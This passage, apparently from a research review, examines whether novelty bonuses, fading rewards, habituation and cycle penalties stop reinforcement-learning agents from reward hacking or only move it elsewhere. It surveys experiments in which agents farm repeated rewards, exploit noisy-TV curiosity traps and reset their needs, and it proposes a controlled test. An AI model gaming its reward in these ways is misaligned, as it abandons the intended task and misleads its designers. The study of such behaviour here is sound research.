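Once a novelty bonus has faded, the task reward alone determines which policy is best. Reward decay lowers the task reward itself, and the total reduction grows with each repetition. In the earlier example with an exploit worth 10 and an intended route worth 6, the agent with a novelty bonus took the intended route at most 25 times. If the exploit instead loses a tenth of its current reward with each use and the intended route loses nothing, the exploit is worth 5.9 after five uses, and the intended route is the better choice from then on.

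This makes decay attractive for cases like CoastRunners. But unlike potential-based rewards, decay is not guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, and it can turn an agent away from good behaviour just as permanently. Its effect depends on which other rewards fade, how fast, and whether they come back.

### What the agent has to remember

Under decay, the same action in the same place can earn 10 on one occasion and 0.1 on another. Researchers call such rewards non-Markovian, meaning that the current state and action aren't enough to determine them. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and is still waiting. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the robot can't tell whether a reward is due. Adding the missing history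 to the state solves the problem. For the coffee, one extra fact is enough, but decay needs a count for everything that fades. (Novelty bonuses depend on counts too, but the counts matter less and less as the bonus shrinks.)

*A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, 2023) works out how fading rewards affect learning. It uses the decay rule given earlier, so state $s$ gives a reward of $\lambda^{n} r(s)$ after $n$ earlier visits.

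Many learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that no equation using only rewards and values can work under decay. The value of the next state includes rewards from returning to $s$ later, and those returns have just lost some of their worth because the agent has used $s$ once more. The agent must therefore know how much of the next state's value comes from going back. The corrected equation is

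$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s') - \gamma(1-\lambda)\,r(s)\,\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(s',s),$$

where $\Phi(s',s)$ is the expected number of future visits to $s$ starting from $s'$, with later visits counting for less because of both discounting and decay. The paper calls $\Phi$ the λ representation. It has a recursive equation of its own, so an agent can learn it from experience.

The correction can be large. If an agent stays on a tile whose reward starts at 10 and halves at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value of staying is about 18, but the ordinary equation gives 100. In a maze with three fading rewards, Moskovitz and colleagues found that agents that assumed too little decay stayed too long at rewarding places, and agents that assumed too much left too early.

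The λ representation describes only future visits and treats every location as unvisited so far. To act well partway through an episode, the agent also needs a memory of its visits, or it must be given the current, reduced rewards. Storing the whole history in the state quickly becomes impractical. With 20 locations, just recording which ones the agent has visited requires distinguishing more than a million combinations.

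*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) studies a broader class of rewards that shrink when the agent has already visited similar states. The paper proves that, under common assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best return in every such problem. Its own algorithm, which pursues the extra reward from each new step, still worked well on tasks such as car racing and exploring a building. But knowing the best policy tells us less about what a trained agent will do under fading rewards than under ordinary ones.

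An agent that anticipates decay may skip an exploit altogether. In one example from Moskovitz and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of three states in a row. The left state pays 10 once and then nothing, and the right state pays 6 every time. An agent that ignores the fading goes left, finds the reward gone, and walks back, for a total of 10 over the first two steps. An agent that expects the fading goes right and collects 11.94 over the same two steps, after discounting. If the left state were an exploit, foresight and the walk back would together keep the agent from using it even once.

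### Several exploits and one intended route

An invented example shows what happens when there are more exploits to choose from. Each of $k$ exploits gives a reward of 10 at first, and each use of an exploit halves that exploit's reward. The intended route gives a reward of 4. The agent knows all the current rewards, can switch between options without penalty, and picks the one with the highest reward.

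Always taking the best current offer can also be the best long-term strategy. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options. In a "rotting" bandit, the rewards can only fall. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that taking the best current offer collects the most total reward when each option fades only through its own use. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) states the same result.

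If the intended route's reward doesn't fade, the agent uses each exploit twice, for rewards of 10 and then 5. A third use would yield only 2.5, less than the intended route's 4. The agent switches to the intended route for good after 2 uses if there is one exploit, and after 40 if there are twenty. The switch takes longer when rewards decay more slowly, because the agent uses each exploit 9 times if each use removes 10 percent of the reward instead of half, and 92 times if each use removes 1 percent.

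During those first 40 choices, the agent would appear to be relocating its reward hacking. It would use each of the twenty exploits once for a reward of 10, then each again for 5, and never take the intended route. An experimenter who stopped the run there would conclude that decay only moves exploitation around, even though the agent would have abandoned the exploits permanently on its next choice.

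Agents that have to estimate the rewards take longer to give up an exploit. If an agent judges the exploit by its average past reward, that average is 10 after the first use, then 7.5, 5.8 and 4.7, and the agent gives up only after the fifth use, when the average falls to 3.9. Older rewards make the exploit look better than it is. The algorithm of Seznec and colleagues deals with this by computing an optimistic estimate from the last reward, another from the last two, another from the last three and so on, and using the lowest. This is safe if rewards only fall, because older rewards then can't make the option look worse than it is.

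Now let the intended route fade at the same rate as the exploits. With one exploit, the agent collects 10, 5, 4, 2.5, 2, 1.25 and 1, alternating between the exploit and the intended route after the first step. Whenever one option pulls ahead, the agent uses it and its reward halves, so in the long run it uses all the options equally often. The exploiting share tends to

$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is one half for a single exploit and about 95 percent for twenty. The rewards also run out. After ten uses each, an exploit pays about 0.01 and the intended route 0.004, and the agent has almost nothing left to learn from.

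In an intermediate case, each exploit loses half its reward with every use and the intended route loses 10 percent. The agent then ends up using the intended route between six and seven times as often as any one exploit. The exploiting share is about 13 percent with one exploit but about 75 percent with twenty, because the small amounts of use add up.

Moskovitz and colleagues ran a similar simulation. They placed one large reward on one side of an environment and many small ones, worth more in total, on the other. Without decay, the best strategy was to reach the large reward and stay there. When each visit removed 90 percent of a reward, the trained agent took each reward for a few steps and moved on to the next. All the rewards were legitimate, but if they had been exploits, the agent would have switched from repeating one exploit to relocating among many. The paper compares its agents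 with a rule from foraging research, which predicts that an animal leaves a patch of food once it yields less than the average for the whole environment. By that rule, an agent abandons each exploit sooner when exploits are plentiful, because the alternatives are better.

### When faded rewards recover

Now suppose the intended route always gives a reward of 4, but an exploit's reward returns to its full 10 once the agent has made five other choices in a row. An agent with six exploits can use them in rotation, because each one has recovered by the time the agent returns to it. The agent then receives 10 at every step, as it would without decay, and never takes the intended route.

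The table compares the three cases. When several options pay the same, the agent takes the one it has left alone longest.

| Exploits | Total exploit uses, if intended route doesn't fade | Long-run exploiting share, if everything fades alike | Long-run exploiting share, if exploits recover and intended route doesn't fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 83% | 91% |
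| 6 | 12 | 86% | 100% |
| 20 | 40 | 95% | 100% |

Once faded rewards can recover, taking the highest current reward is no longer always the best strategy. With five exploits, an agent that does this reuses each one for half the reward before it has recovered, and averages about 7.2 per step. It could average 9 by repeating a cycle in which it uses each exploit once, then takes the intended route for one step only to let the exploits recover.

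In *rebounding bandits*, rewards recover more gradually. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of song recommendations, where a listener tires of a song and enjoys it again after a break. Each option has a satiation level that rises with use and shrinks by a constant factor at every step, and the reward is a base amount minus a multiple of that level. Liu and colleagues prove that if all options are identical and nothing is random, the best policy over any length of time is to cycle through them in a fixed order.

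Alternating between just two exploits can be enough to earn more than the intended route. Suppose the base reward is 10, each point of satiation reduces the reward by 10, and satiation halves at every step. An agent that repeats one exploit ends up earning nothing. If it alternates between two, the reward from each settles at about 6.7, compared with 4 from the intended route. It does slightly better, averaging about 7.0, if it takes the intended route every third step, which gives satiation for both exploits longer to fade.

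Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) note in *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* that finding the best schedule is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. But they also construct simple schedules that use each option at regular intervals. In the long run, these schedules earn at least half of the best possible reward, and closer to all of it when the agent can choose many options at once. The difficulty of finding the best schedule therefore gives designers little protection.

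Agents can also learn to rotate among options without knowing the recovery times. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), an option's reward depends on how long ago the agent last chose it, and the paper's algorithms learn these patterns and plan sequences of choices. *State-Separated SARSA* (2024) takes a similar approach using a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the agent also observes the time since it last used each option. The method provably converges to the best policy given enough experience.

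Faded rewards can recover in ways that are easy to overlook. Many experiments reset all counts at the start of each episode, which restores the full reward for every exploit. In the example where only exploits fade, an agent with one exploit and ten choices per episode would exploit in 20 percent of its choices forever, and an agent with five exploits would exploit in all of them. Moskovitz and colleagues rely on such resets because their agents would otherwise eventually use up every reward in the environment. They also suggest replacing the exponent $n$ with $n/m$, where $m$ is the time since the last visit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a state visited ten times gives 0.1 percent of its original reward one step after the last visit, 50 percent after ten steps and 93 percent after a hundred.

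Even if a faded reward never recovers, an agent may postpone an exploit instead of giving it up. If the exploit fades only with use and the intended work is available only for a limited time, an agent that plans ahead does the intended work first and saves the exploit for later. Seznec and colleagues show that when some rewards fade with use and others with time, always taking the highest current reward is no longer the best plan. With rewards between 0 and 1, this rule loses about a quarter of a point per step in the worst case, compared with the best plan. No learning method can guarantee losing less than about an eighth, because the agent can't know in advance how long each reward will last.

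### What suppression requires

In these examples, decay ends exploitation permanently only if the faded rewards stay faded and the intended route keeps its reward. When both conditions hold, the time this takes depends on how many exploits the similarity measure counts as distinct. As with novelty bonuses, counting 100 trivial versions of one exploit separately multiplies its profitable uses by 100, here from 2 to 200.

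A measure that puts all versions of an exploit in one group solves this. Prajapat and colleagues describe a task with such groups, in which an agent collects items of several types and gets no reward for taking more than a set number of each. A similar cap could limit a family of exploits without anyone listing each one. It is difficult, however, to define groups that include an exploit's variations but exclude intended behaviour that resembles it.

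A designer who can recognise the intended work well enough to exempt it from decay could instead stop rewarding everything else. This is a strong objection, but decay can still help when the designer can't list the exploits but knows that the intended work doesn't need repeating. For example, a robot that has to find the exit of a maze has no reason to collect the same coin fifty times. Or the designer may know of a few events that should recur, such as crossing the finishing line at the end of each lap, and exempt only those. Decay suits such tasks far better than it suits cleaning the same kitchen every day, where counting repetitions may not distinguish good work from a repeated exploit.

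The reward for intended work can also avoid fading without an explicit exemption if that work is naturally more varied than the exploits. In the earlier example with decay rates of 50 and 10 percent, the entire difference could arise because the similarity measure counts most of the intended behaviour as new. But this advantage disappears if the agent learns to vary its exploits as well.

### Diminishing rewards between competing agents

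Sun, Chang and colleagues used fading rewards to make strong agents leave something for weaker ones (*Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, 2018). In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a 5-by-5 grid. One agent can move two squares per round and the other only one. An apple reappears five rounds after an agent takes it, and an episode lasts 1,000 rounds. In Hunter Prey, the agents chase a single prey that reappears elsewhere after each catch.

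Each agent adds up its task rewards over a recent window, five rounds in Gathering and ten in Hunter Prey. This total becomes part of the agent's state and determines the size of its next reward. Sun and colleagues tried three rules. The first shrank the reward exponentially as the total rose, the second cut it to zero above a threshold, and the third turned it into a penalty above the threshold. Because old rewards drop out of the window, a short break restores the full reward.

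The weaker agents collected noticeably more under these rules, though the stronger ones still had an advantage. The total collected tended to fall, since new apples and prey appear only after an agent has taken the old ones. When apples were scarce, the rules changed little. That fits the design, because an agent that rarely finds an apple rarely has a high recent total. For the same reason, the rules would not prevent an exploit that gives large but infrequent rewards.

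Neither game contained a loophole. The designers wanted agents to take apples, within limits, and an agent that took fewer had no unintended way to score instead. The study shows that learning agents respond to a fading reward and that the fading can reduce useful output, but it could not test whether exploitation moves elsewhere.

### Habituation and comparison

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want. They gave simulated agents a reward made of three parts:

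$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,\bigl(r - Q(s,a)\bigr) + w_3\,(r - \rho).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent has learned to expect from its action. The middle term, habituation, subtracts that expectation from the reward. The last term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level $\rho$. For each environment, the researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that led to the most task reward.

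The main environments were 7-by-7 grids with food worth 1 per step, some poison, and some squares that were hard to leave. The table shows the average task reward over an agent's lifetime.

| Environment | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, 2,500 steps | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands at random after eating, 12,500 steps | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
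| Food moves every 1,250 steps, 5,000 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped everywhere because it made empty squares unattractive. With an aspiration level of 0.9, each visit to an empty square counted as a loss of 0.9, so the agent valued squares it hadn't tried more highly. Habituation on its own made a clear difference only when the food moved. An ordinary agent that had eaten in one spot for a long time valued it so highly that it stayed long after the food had gone. In a small example, the value of the food square settled at 100 for the ordinary agent but only 1.04 for the agent with both habituation and comparison, which left much sooner.

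That is a cure for one kind of lock-in, where an agent keeps returning to a place that no longer pays. A task exploit usually does keep paying, and there this form of habituation would do much less. Once learning settles, the formula for $f$ implies

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{(w_1+w_2+w_3)\,r - w_3\,\rho}{1+w_2} + \frac{\gamma}{1+w_2}\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Apart from the aspiration level, this is the ordinary equation with a smaller reward and a smaller discount factor. The habituated agent scales down all rewards equally, whether they come from a familiar exploit or an unfamiliar one, and looks less far ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_2 = 0.9$, the weight that worked best for habituation alone when the food moved, the effective discount factor is about 0.52, so a reward five steps away counts for only about 4 percent as much as an immediate one. If an exploit is nearby and the intended goal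 is far away, this makes the exploit *more* attractive relative to the goal. Decay that depends on the number of uses can instead reduce the exploit's reward to zero.

In larger grids of 13 by 13 squares, comparison also led some agents to avoid the food. Eating sent the agent back to its starting area, where repeated disappointment had made the squares' values very negative. In one run, an agent next to the food had learned a route that took three steps instead of one. Adding habituation prevented this, since an agent that already expects little from a place is less disappointed by it. Lowering the aspiration level halfway through also helped, while setting it too high produced poor policies.

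In a separate test, the agents chose among ten options with random rewards. When all ten had nearly the same average, comparison didn't improve the agents' scores (about 4,790 points with or without it) and only lowered their rewards by their own measure. An agent facing many similar exploits would be in a similar position.

The tasks had no loophole here either. The agents were rewarded for finding food, which was also what the researchers wanted them to do. The search kept whichever weights earned the most task reward, so if there had been an exploit, it would also have favoured weights that helped an agent find it.

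### Penalising cycles

Another way to discourage repetition is to penalize it. In *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023) subtract 1 from the reward whenever an agent repeats a state-action pair within an episode. The penalty applies to the step just before the repeat, and learning then spreads it to the steps that led there.

The method applies the same rule to several views of the agent's surroundings at once, from 9 by 9 squares down to the two squares around its position. For example, an agent that turns left four times ends up where it began. In the full view, this cycle belongs to one particular place, but in a small view it looks the same almost anywhere, so the agent learns to avoid it throughout the maze. Smaller views give a coarser measure of similarity, and the agent combines what it learns from each view.

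Wagner and colleagues tested this on MiniGrid, a set of mazes with keys, doors and obstacles, and on MiniHack, which has more objects and up to 75 actions. The agent learned faster than several curiosity methods in many of the mazes, and it was the only agent compared that succeeded on a MiniHack river-crossing task. It struggled where objects came in many colours because it stored each view in a table, so a familiar scene with a differently coloured key counted as new. In a corridor task with only one colour, it learned faster than NovelD, the novelty method of Zhang and colleagues, in all but the largest version. The same weakness with colours would let an agent escape the penalty by making harmless changes to a loop.

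MiniGrid agents earn a reward only for reaching the final goal, so they had no rewarding loop to exploit. A loop that did earn rewards could yield a net gain despite the penalty, because the penalty is the same for each repeat. If a four-step loop earned 10 points per lap and each step carried a 1-point penalty, the agent would gain 6 points per lap for as long as the episode lasted. To stop it, the designers would have to set the penalty above 2.5 points per step, and an agent driving laps as intended would incur that penalty too.

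## Controlled experiments in games and grid mazes

Testing whether a bonus relocates reward hacking requires a task with a known exploit, a bonus, and a record of where the agent spends its time. Experiments in classic reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a game or maze from scratch, tend to have at most two of these.

### Three bonuses in five mazes

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured how added rewards change an agent's behavior as well as its score in five MiniGrid mazes. One is an empty room, and FourRooms has four connected rooms with a random start and goal. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. The two DoorKey mazes, 8 and 16 squares wide, put the goal behind a locked door, so the agent must fetch a key first. The agent gets the task reward only if it succeeds, and the reward is larger for faster solutions.

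The researchers tested a count bonus, a curiosity reward, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing its actions more randomly. They trained agents with each of these, with and without generalized reward matching (which subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode), and with no bonus. They ran each combination ten times per maze. The paper gives the length of a run as 20.48 million frames, but its other settings multiply to 2.048 million and its discussion mentions 2 million, so the agents may have trained for only about a tenth as long as the larger figure suggests.

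In the small DoorKey maze, agents without a bonus failed in two of ten runs and averaged a final reward of 0.78, compared with about 0.95 for an agent that solves the maze well. Agents with a count bonus learned fastest. In the large DoorKey maze, only agents with a count bonus learned the task. They succeeded in four of ten runs, or six with reward matching. In RedBlueDoors, agents without a bonus again failed in two of ten runs, while agents with a count bonus and agents with curiosity each succeeded in all ten.

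In FourRooms, by contrast, every bonus except the matched entropy reward lowered the average reward. The agents with bonuses also didn't cover noticeably more of the maze.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps in each of ten versions of a maze and recorded the share of time they spent on each square. Policy divergence is the absolute difference between an agent's share and that of the agents without a bonus, summed over all squares. It ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the fraction of time the two spend in different places. The table leaves out the large DoorKey maze, which most agents never learned.

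| Added reward | Small DoorKey | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Count, matched | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy, matched | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity, matched | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The largest value, 0.99, means that the agent spent about half its time in different places from an agent trained without a bonus. It had learned to go to the red door and then ignored the blue one. But in the empty room, the entropy reward's value of 0.77 came from agents that took a better route than those trained without a bonus. Divergence therefore doesn't show whether a bonus helped or hurt. It also lacks a clear baseline, because two agents trained without a bonus would differ somewhat too, and the researchers don't report by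 how much.

Reward matching is meant to leave the best policy unchanged, but it brought behaviour closer to that of agents without a bonus in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. It helped most in RedBlueDoors, where it nearly halved the divergence under the entropy reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that training may have been too short for the guarantee to apply.

They use "reward hacking" to mean bonus exploits, which they look for by eye on heatmaps of the agents' positions. Their examples are trained agents that still visit the edges of the small DoorKey maze, or that keep searching rooms in FourRooms instead of heading for the goal. This is fairly weak evidence, because an agent that hasn't finished learning would also wander. They even say that some reward hacking improved the final policy, which is a very loose use of the term. Reaching the goal was the only way to earn task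 reward, so the mazes contained no task exploit for the agents to give up.

### A television with a remote control

A well-known experiment deliberately adds a way to exploit the curiosity bonus. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a 3D maze of nine rooms in which the agent starts as far as possible from the goal and gets a reward only for reaching it. No agent found the goal without curiosity, but agents given a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

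The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The next channel was unpredictable, so every switch earned a curiosity reward that never faded. This exploit slowed learning drastically, but some runs still learned to reach the goal consistently given enough time. The task reward was still available, and an agent that reached the goal by chance often enough could presumably learn to prefer it to the television.

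The remote control matters because one of the two curiosity rewards in this experiment was designed to ignore noise. That reward was based on predicting only features that help identify the agent's own last action, which should filter out things the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. But it doesn't filter out a television that the agent can change with a remote.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) found the same weakness in MiniGrid, Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. In the two video games, an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs. Random network distillation was also drawn to the photographs, although its prediction target is never random. The researchers suspect that there were too many unfamiliar pictures to exhaust. An exploit with endless versions would be similar. The researchers'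 own agent predicts how unpredictable the next frame will be and subtracts that from its curiosity reward. It was almost unaffected by the noise in MiniGrid and did far better than the other agents in the video games. This correction removes the reward for randomness, but a predictable task exploit would still earn as much reward as before.

They also studied a trap that nobody had added on purpose, in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Leaving a maze and coming back moves the banks to random places, and the player can drop dynamite that is hard to predict. An agent trained only on curiosity kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite. Its game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. With the correction for randomness, the agent covered more of the maze but scored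 lower, so game score was a misleading measure of exploration.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes the problem as unsolved. It proposes rewarding the agent for improving its predictions, which the agent can't do for a random channel.

### Bonuses across the Atari games

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested how much bonuses help when every agent uses the same learning algorithm. They combined Rainbow, a strong game-playing algorithm, with four bonuses: two kinds of pseudo-count, a curiosity reward, and random network distillation. They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally takes a random one.

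On Montezuma's Revenge, both pseudo-counts and random network distillation averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far above ε-greedy. On six other games with rare rewards, bonuses made no visible difference, except that ε-greedy did clearly better on Gravitar. Across 60 games, bonuses helped on a few and did about as much damage on others. Retuning two of the methods on easier games didn't change this, and neither did training for a billion frames. If a bonus reliably freed agents from poor habits, it should have helped more widely. (Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already do part of the job, because it often retrains on rare but important experiences.)

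Some of these games may contain task exploits. An appendix reproduces a classification by Bellemare and colleagues that lists eight games, including Seaquest and Road Runner, under "Score Exploit". The appendix doesn't define the term, but it seems to mean that an agent can score well without playing as intended. After 50 million frames, all the agents with bonuses scored within 2 percent of ε-greedy on Road Runner. On Seaquest, an agent using one of the pseudo-counts scored 19,228 points, against 4,916 for ε-greedy. The bonus may have led to better play or to a better exploit, but the study recorded only the score, which would rise in either case.

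### Rewards that measure nothing

In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal doubt that random network distillation works by rewarding novelty, the usual explanation for these bonuses. In a small grid without task rewards, its bonus in one corner rose from zero in the tenth episode to about 0.2 in the twentieth, when it was the highest in the grid. At each of the five points they checked from the fifteenth episode on, their agent earned less of the bonus than an agent moving at random would have.

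Other bonuses have similar problems. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared bonuses with true visit counts in a grid that the agent sees as images. One pseudo-count method gave the same bonus to squares visited once and squares visited 25 times. Random network distillation followed the true counts better, but with a lot of scatter.

Mahankali and colleagues then built a reward unrelated to novelty. A random neural network assigns a number to every screen, and the agent receives the discounted change in that number at each step, as in potential-based shaping. The program re-randomises the network's last layer at regular intervals, which changes all the numbers. They tested this reward on 13 Atari games where random network distillation clearly beats bonus-free PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Scores in the table are scaled so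 that bonus-free PPO is 0 and random network distillation is 1.

| Added reward | All 13 games | Bowling | Venture | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, redrawn regularly | 0.73 | 2.29 | 1.02 | 0.22 |
| Random, never redrawn | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Random, redrawn, paid per screen instead of per change | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Random network distillation, paid per change | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

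The redrawn random reward beat random network distillation on seven of the 13 games and achieved over 70 percent of that method's overall gain. So on many games, most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on measuring novelty. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that changing the rewards disturbs the policy, which makes the agent try other things.

Such a disturbance could also push an agent off an exploit that it settled on too early, but not for the reason usually given for novelty bonuses. A true count bonus makes an exploit relatively less attractive because the agent has repeated it. A random disturbance is as likely to push the agent off the intended behaviour as off the exploit, and which one the agent settles on next depends on the task reward.

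The main reason not to dismiss novelty altogether is that the random reward achieved only 22 percent of the gain in Montezuma's Revenge. Mahankali and colleagues attribute this to the random reward never fading. Still, an experimenter who credits a novelty bonus with ending an exploit should also test random rewards of the same size.

### Does more exploration mean more hacking?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. They tested several remedies, such as rewards with several objectives and constraints on behaviour, but no novelty bonus or reward decay. Their only result on exploration is a difference between the algorithms A3C and SAC. In the episodes that experts labelled, A3C hacked its reward 26.4 percent of the time and SAC 17.8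 percent. They attribute the difference to A3C's aggressive exploration.

This would fit the theory, since more exploration helps an agent find high-reward exploits. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and SAC adds a reward for random behaviour, so it's an odd example of an algorithm that explores little. A proper test would vary the amount of exploration within one algorithm.

The data also have problems, so the hacking rates deserve little weight as evidence about exploration. The paper reports that hacking emerges between episodes 200 and 800, but its 15,247 episodes are spread over 750 runs (ten for each pairing of 15 environments and five algorithms), or about 20 episodes per run. Experts labelled only 2,156 episodes. The researchers' own detectors labelled the other 13,091, which the paper acknowledges is circular.

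### Fading rewards that refill

Metoyer comes closest to testing reward decay on an exploit. In the small DoorKey maze, the agents' needs grew back after being satisfied, so they could keep earning reward by picking up the key repeatedly. The table shows how often they did this when needs grew back at different speeds.

| Steps for an empty need to refill | Runs that ended up farming |
|---|---|
| 640 | 0 of 20 |
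| 160 | 0 of 20 |
| 60 | 4 of 20 |
| 40 | 9 of 20 |
| 30 | 18 of 20 |

The direction is unsurprising, but farming was never the best policy here. The farming agents settled on relieving one need while the others filled up, which gave them a negative total reward, whereas solving the maze would have given them a high one. In a second maze, KeyCorridor, agents also picked up the key repeatedly early in training, up to about 28 times per episode in the typical run at the fastest refill speed, but no run was still farming at the end of training.

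The clearest comparison comes from runs in which Metoyer switched off a common step that rescales the learning signal in every batch. When the bonus stayed the same for each repeat, all 20 runs farmed it, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. With the fading reward, all 40 runs solved the maze and none farmed the reward. In other runs, all 20 with a reward given once per event also succeeded.

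Metoyer then gave the agents a reset action that emptied all their needs at once, and rewarded them for the relief. Only 2 of 80 runs solved the maze, against 71 of 80 without the action. The agents hadn't learned a routine of pressing the reset, although the result looks like relocation from one exploit to another. Their choices stayed close to random, and at the slower refill speed they pressed the reset less often than chance. Almost any behaviour kept their needs low, so they never learned the maze. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 runs solved it.

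A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used an automated search to choose how much reward each event gave and how fast each need refilled. The selected design rewarded only the first pick-up, drop and door change in each episode, and refilled only the need for new views. Agents trained with it averaged a success rate of 0.829 over training in the small DoorKey maze. With a free reset action, which was not available during the search, the average fell to 0.136.

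These experiments show that fading can suppress a known exploit in a trained agent but fails when the agent can undo the fading. However, the agent exploited a reward that Metoyer had added. It still received the task reward only for reaching the goal.

### The missing test

In classic reinforcement learning, no one appears to have published an experiment that puts a deliberate exploit in the task reward and then adds a count bonus or makes that reward fade. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) uses something similar to such an exploit. It adds a "drug" fruit to the game Snake that gives more reward than ordinary fruit but leaves the agent worse off afterwards, and works out when a learning agent will become addicted.

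*PokeRL* (2026) tests penalties against naturally occurring loops in Pokémon Red. The agent receives a small penalty once it has visited a tile more than three times in an episode, a larger one beyond five visits, and further penalties for repetitive button presses and for circling. The paper compares 1,000 episodes from before and after the change. But it counts an episode as a loop if the agent visits one position more than ten times or triggers the pattern detector more than 20 times. These criteria measure almost exactly the behavior that the penalties discourage, so an agent that learned to circle more widely would appear to have stopped looping.

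A direct test could use a grid with a racetrack and a side room. A lap takes 40 steps and passes ten checkpoints worth 1 point each, so driving laps earns 0.25 points per step. The side room contains one, five or twenty buttons that give points whenever the agent steps on them, which it can do every second step. Buttons worth 0.3 points would earn 0.15 per step, less than driving laps, while buttons worth 0.8 would earn 0.4, more than driving laps. The hidden score counts only laps. A flickering screen in one corner gives the agent a way to exploit the novelty bonus. Agents with fading rewards would also need to see how much each event is currently worth.

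The theory makes different predictions for the long run, assuming that the bonus vanishes and that the agent learns well:

| Training reward | Buttons pay less than laps | Buttons pay more than laps |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Laps, unless the agent locks in on a button | Buttons |
| Count bonus | Laps | Buttons |
| Random rewards of the same size | Laps, if they dislodge the agent | Buttons |
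| All task rewards fade | A mixture, until little reward is left | A mixture, until little reward is left |
| Only buttons fade | Laps | Laps |
| Only buttons fade, and they recover | Laps | Laps and buttons, or only buttons if there are enough |

The experimenter should repeat the tests of the count bonus and the fading rewards with a similarity measure that compares raw images, and let the buttons change colour. If the theory is right, the agent will treat each colour as new and use the buttons for longer.

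Twenty runs per condition would be too few, because in Metoyer's experiment a difference between 4 and 9 farmers out of 20 could easily have been chance. Forty runs for each combination of six rewards, two button values and three numbers of buttons would make 1,440 runs. Metoyer's reward search used slightly more, 1,560, so the main test is feasible.

The experimenter would record the share of steps spent on each button and on all buttons combined, the time near the screen, the task reward and the number of laps. Together, these measures would distinguish suppression from relocation, including relocation from the buttons to the screen. The environment can log all of them exactly, so the result wouldn't depend on detectors or heatmaps.

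Finally, the experimenter should remove the remedy and keep training. An agent that left the buttons because laps earn more reward should keep driving laps. If the buttons yield more reward, even an agent that had stopped using them should eventually return to them, and designers would have to keep the remedy in place for as long as the agent keeps learning.

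## Case reports: agents that exploited their own novelty reward

There is no direct test, but some evidence comes from researchers who trained agents for other purposes and described the exploits they ran into. The fullest accounts are of agents playing Pokémon Red, Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack. Some of these agents exploited the novelty bonus itself, while others had a novelty bonus but exploited a different reward.

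### Watching the water in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, the player walks from town to town, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to fight gym leaders. The programmer Peter Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues quote, first rewarded an agent for reaching new screens. The program compared each screen with an index of shrunken screenshots. If none matched closely enough, the agent earned a reward and the program added the screen to the index.

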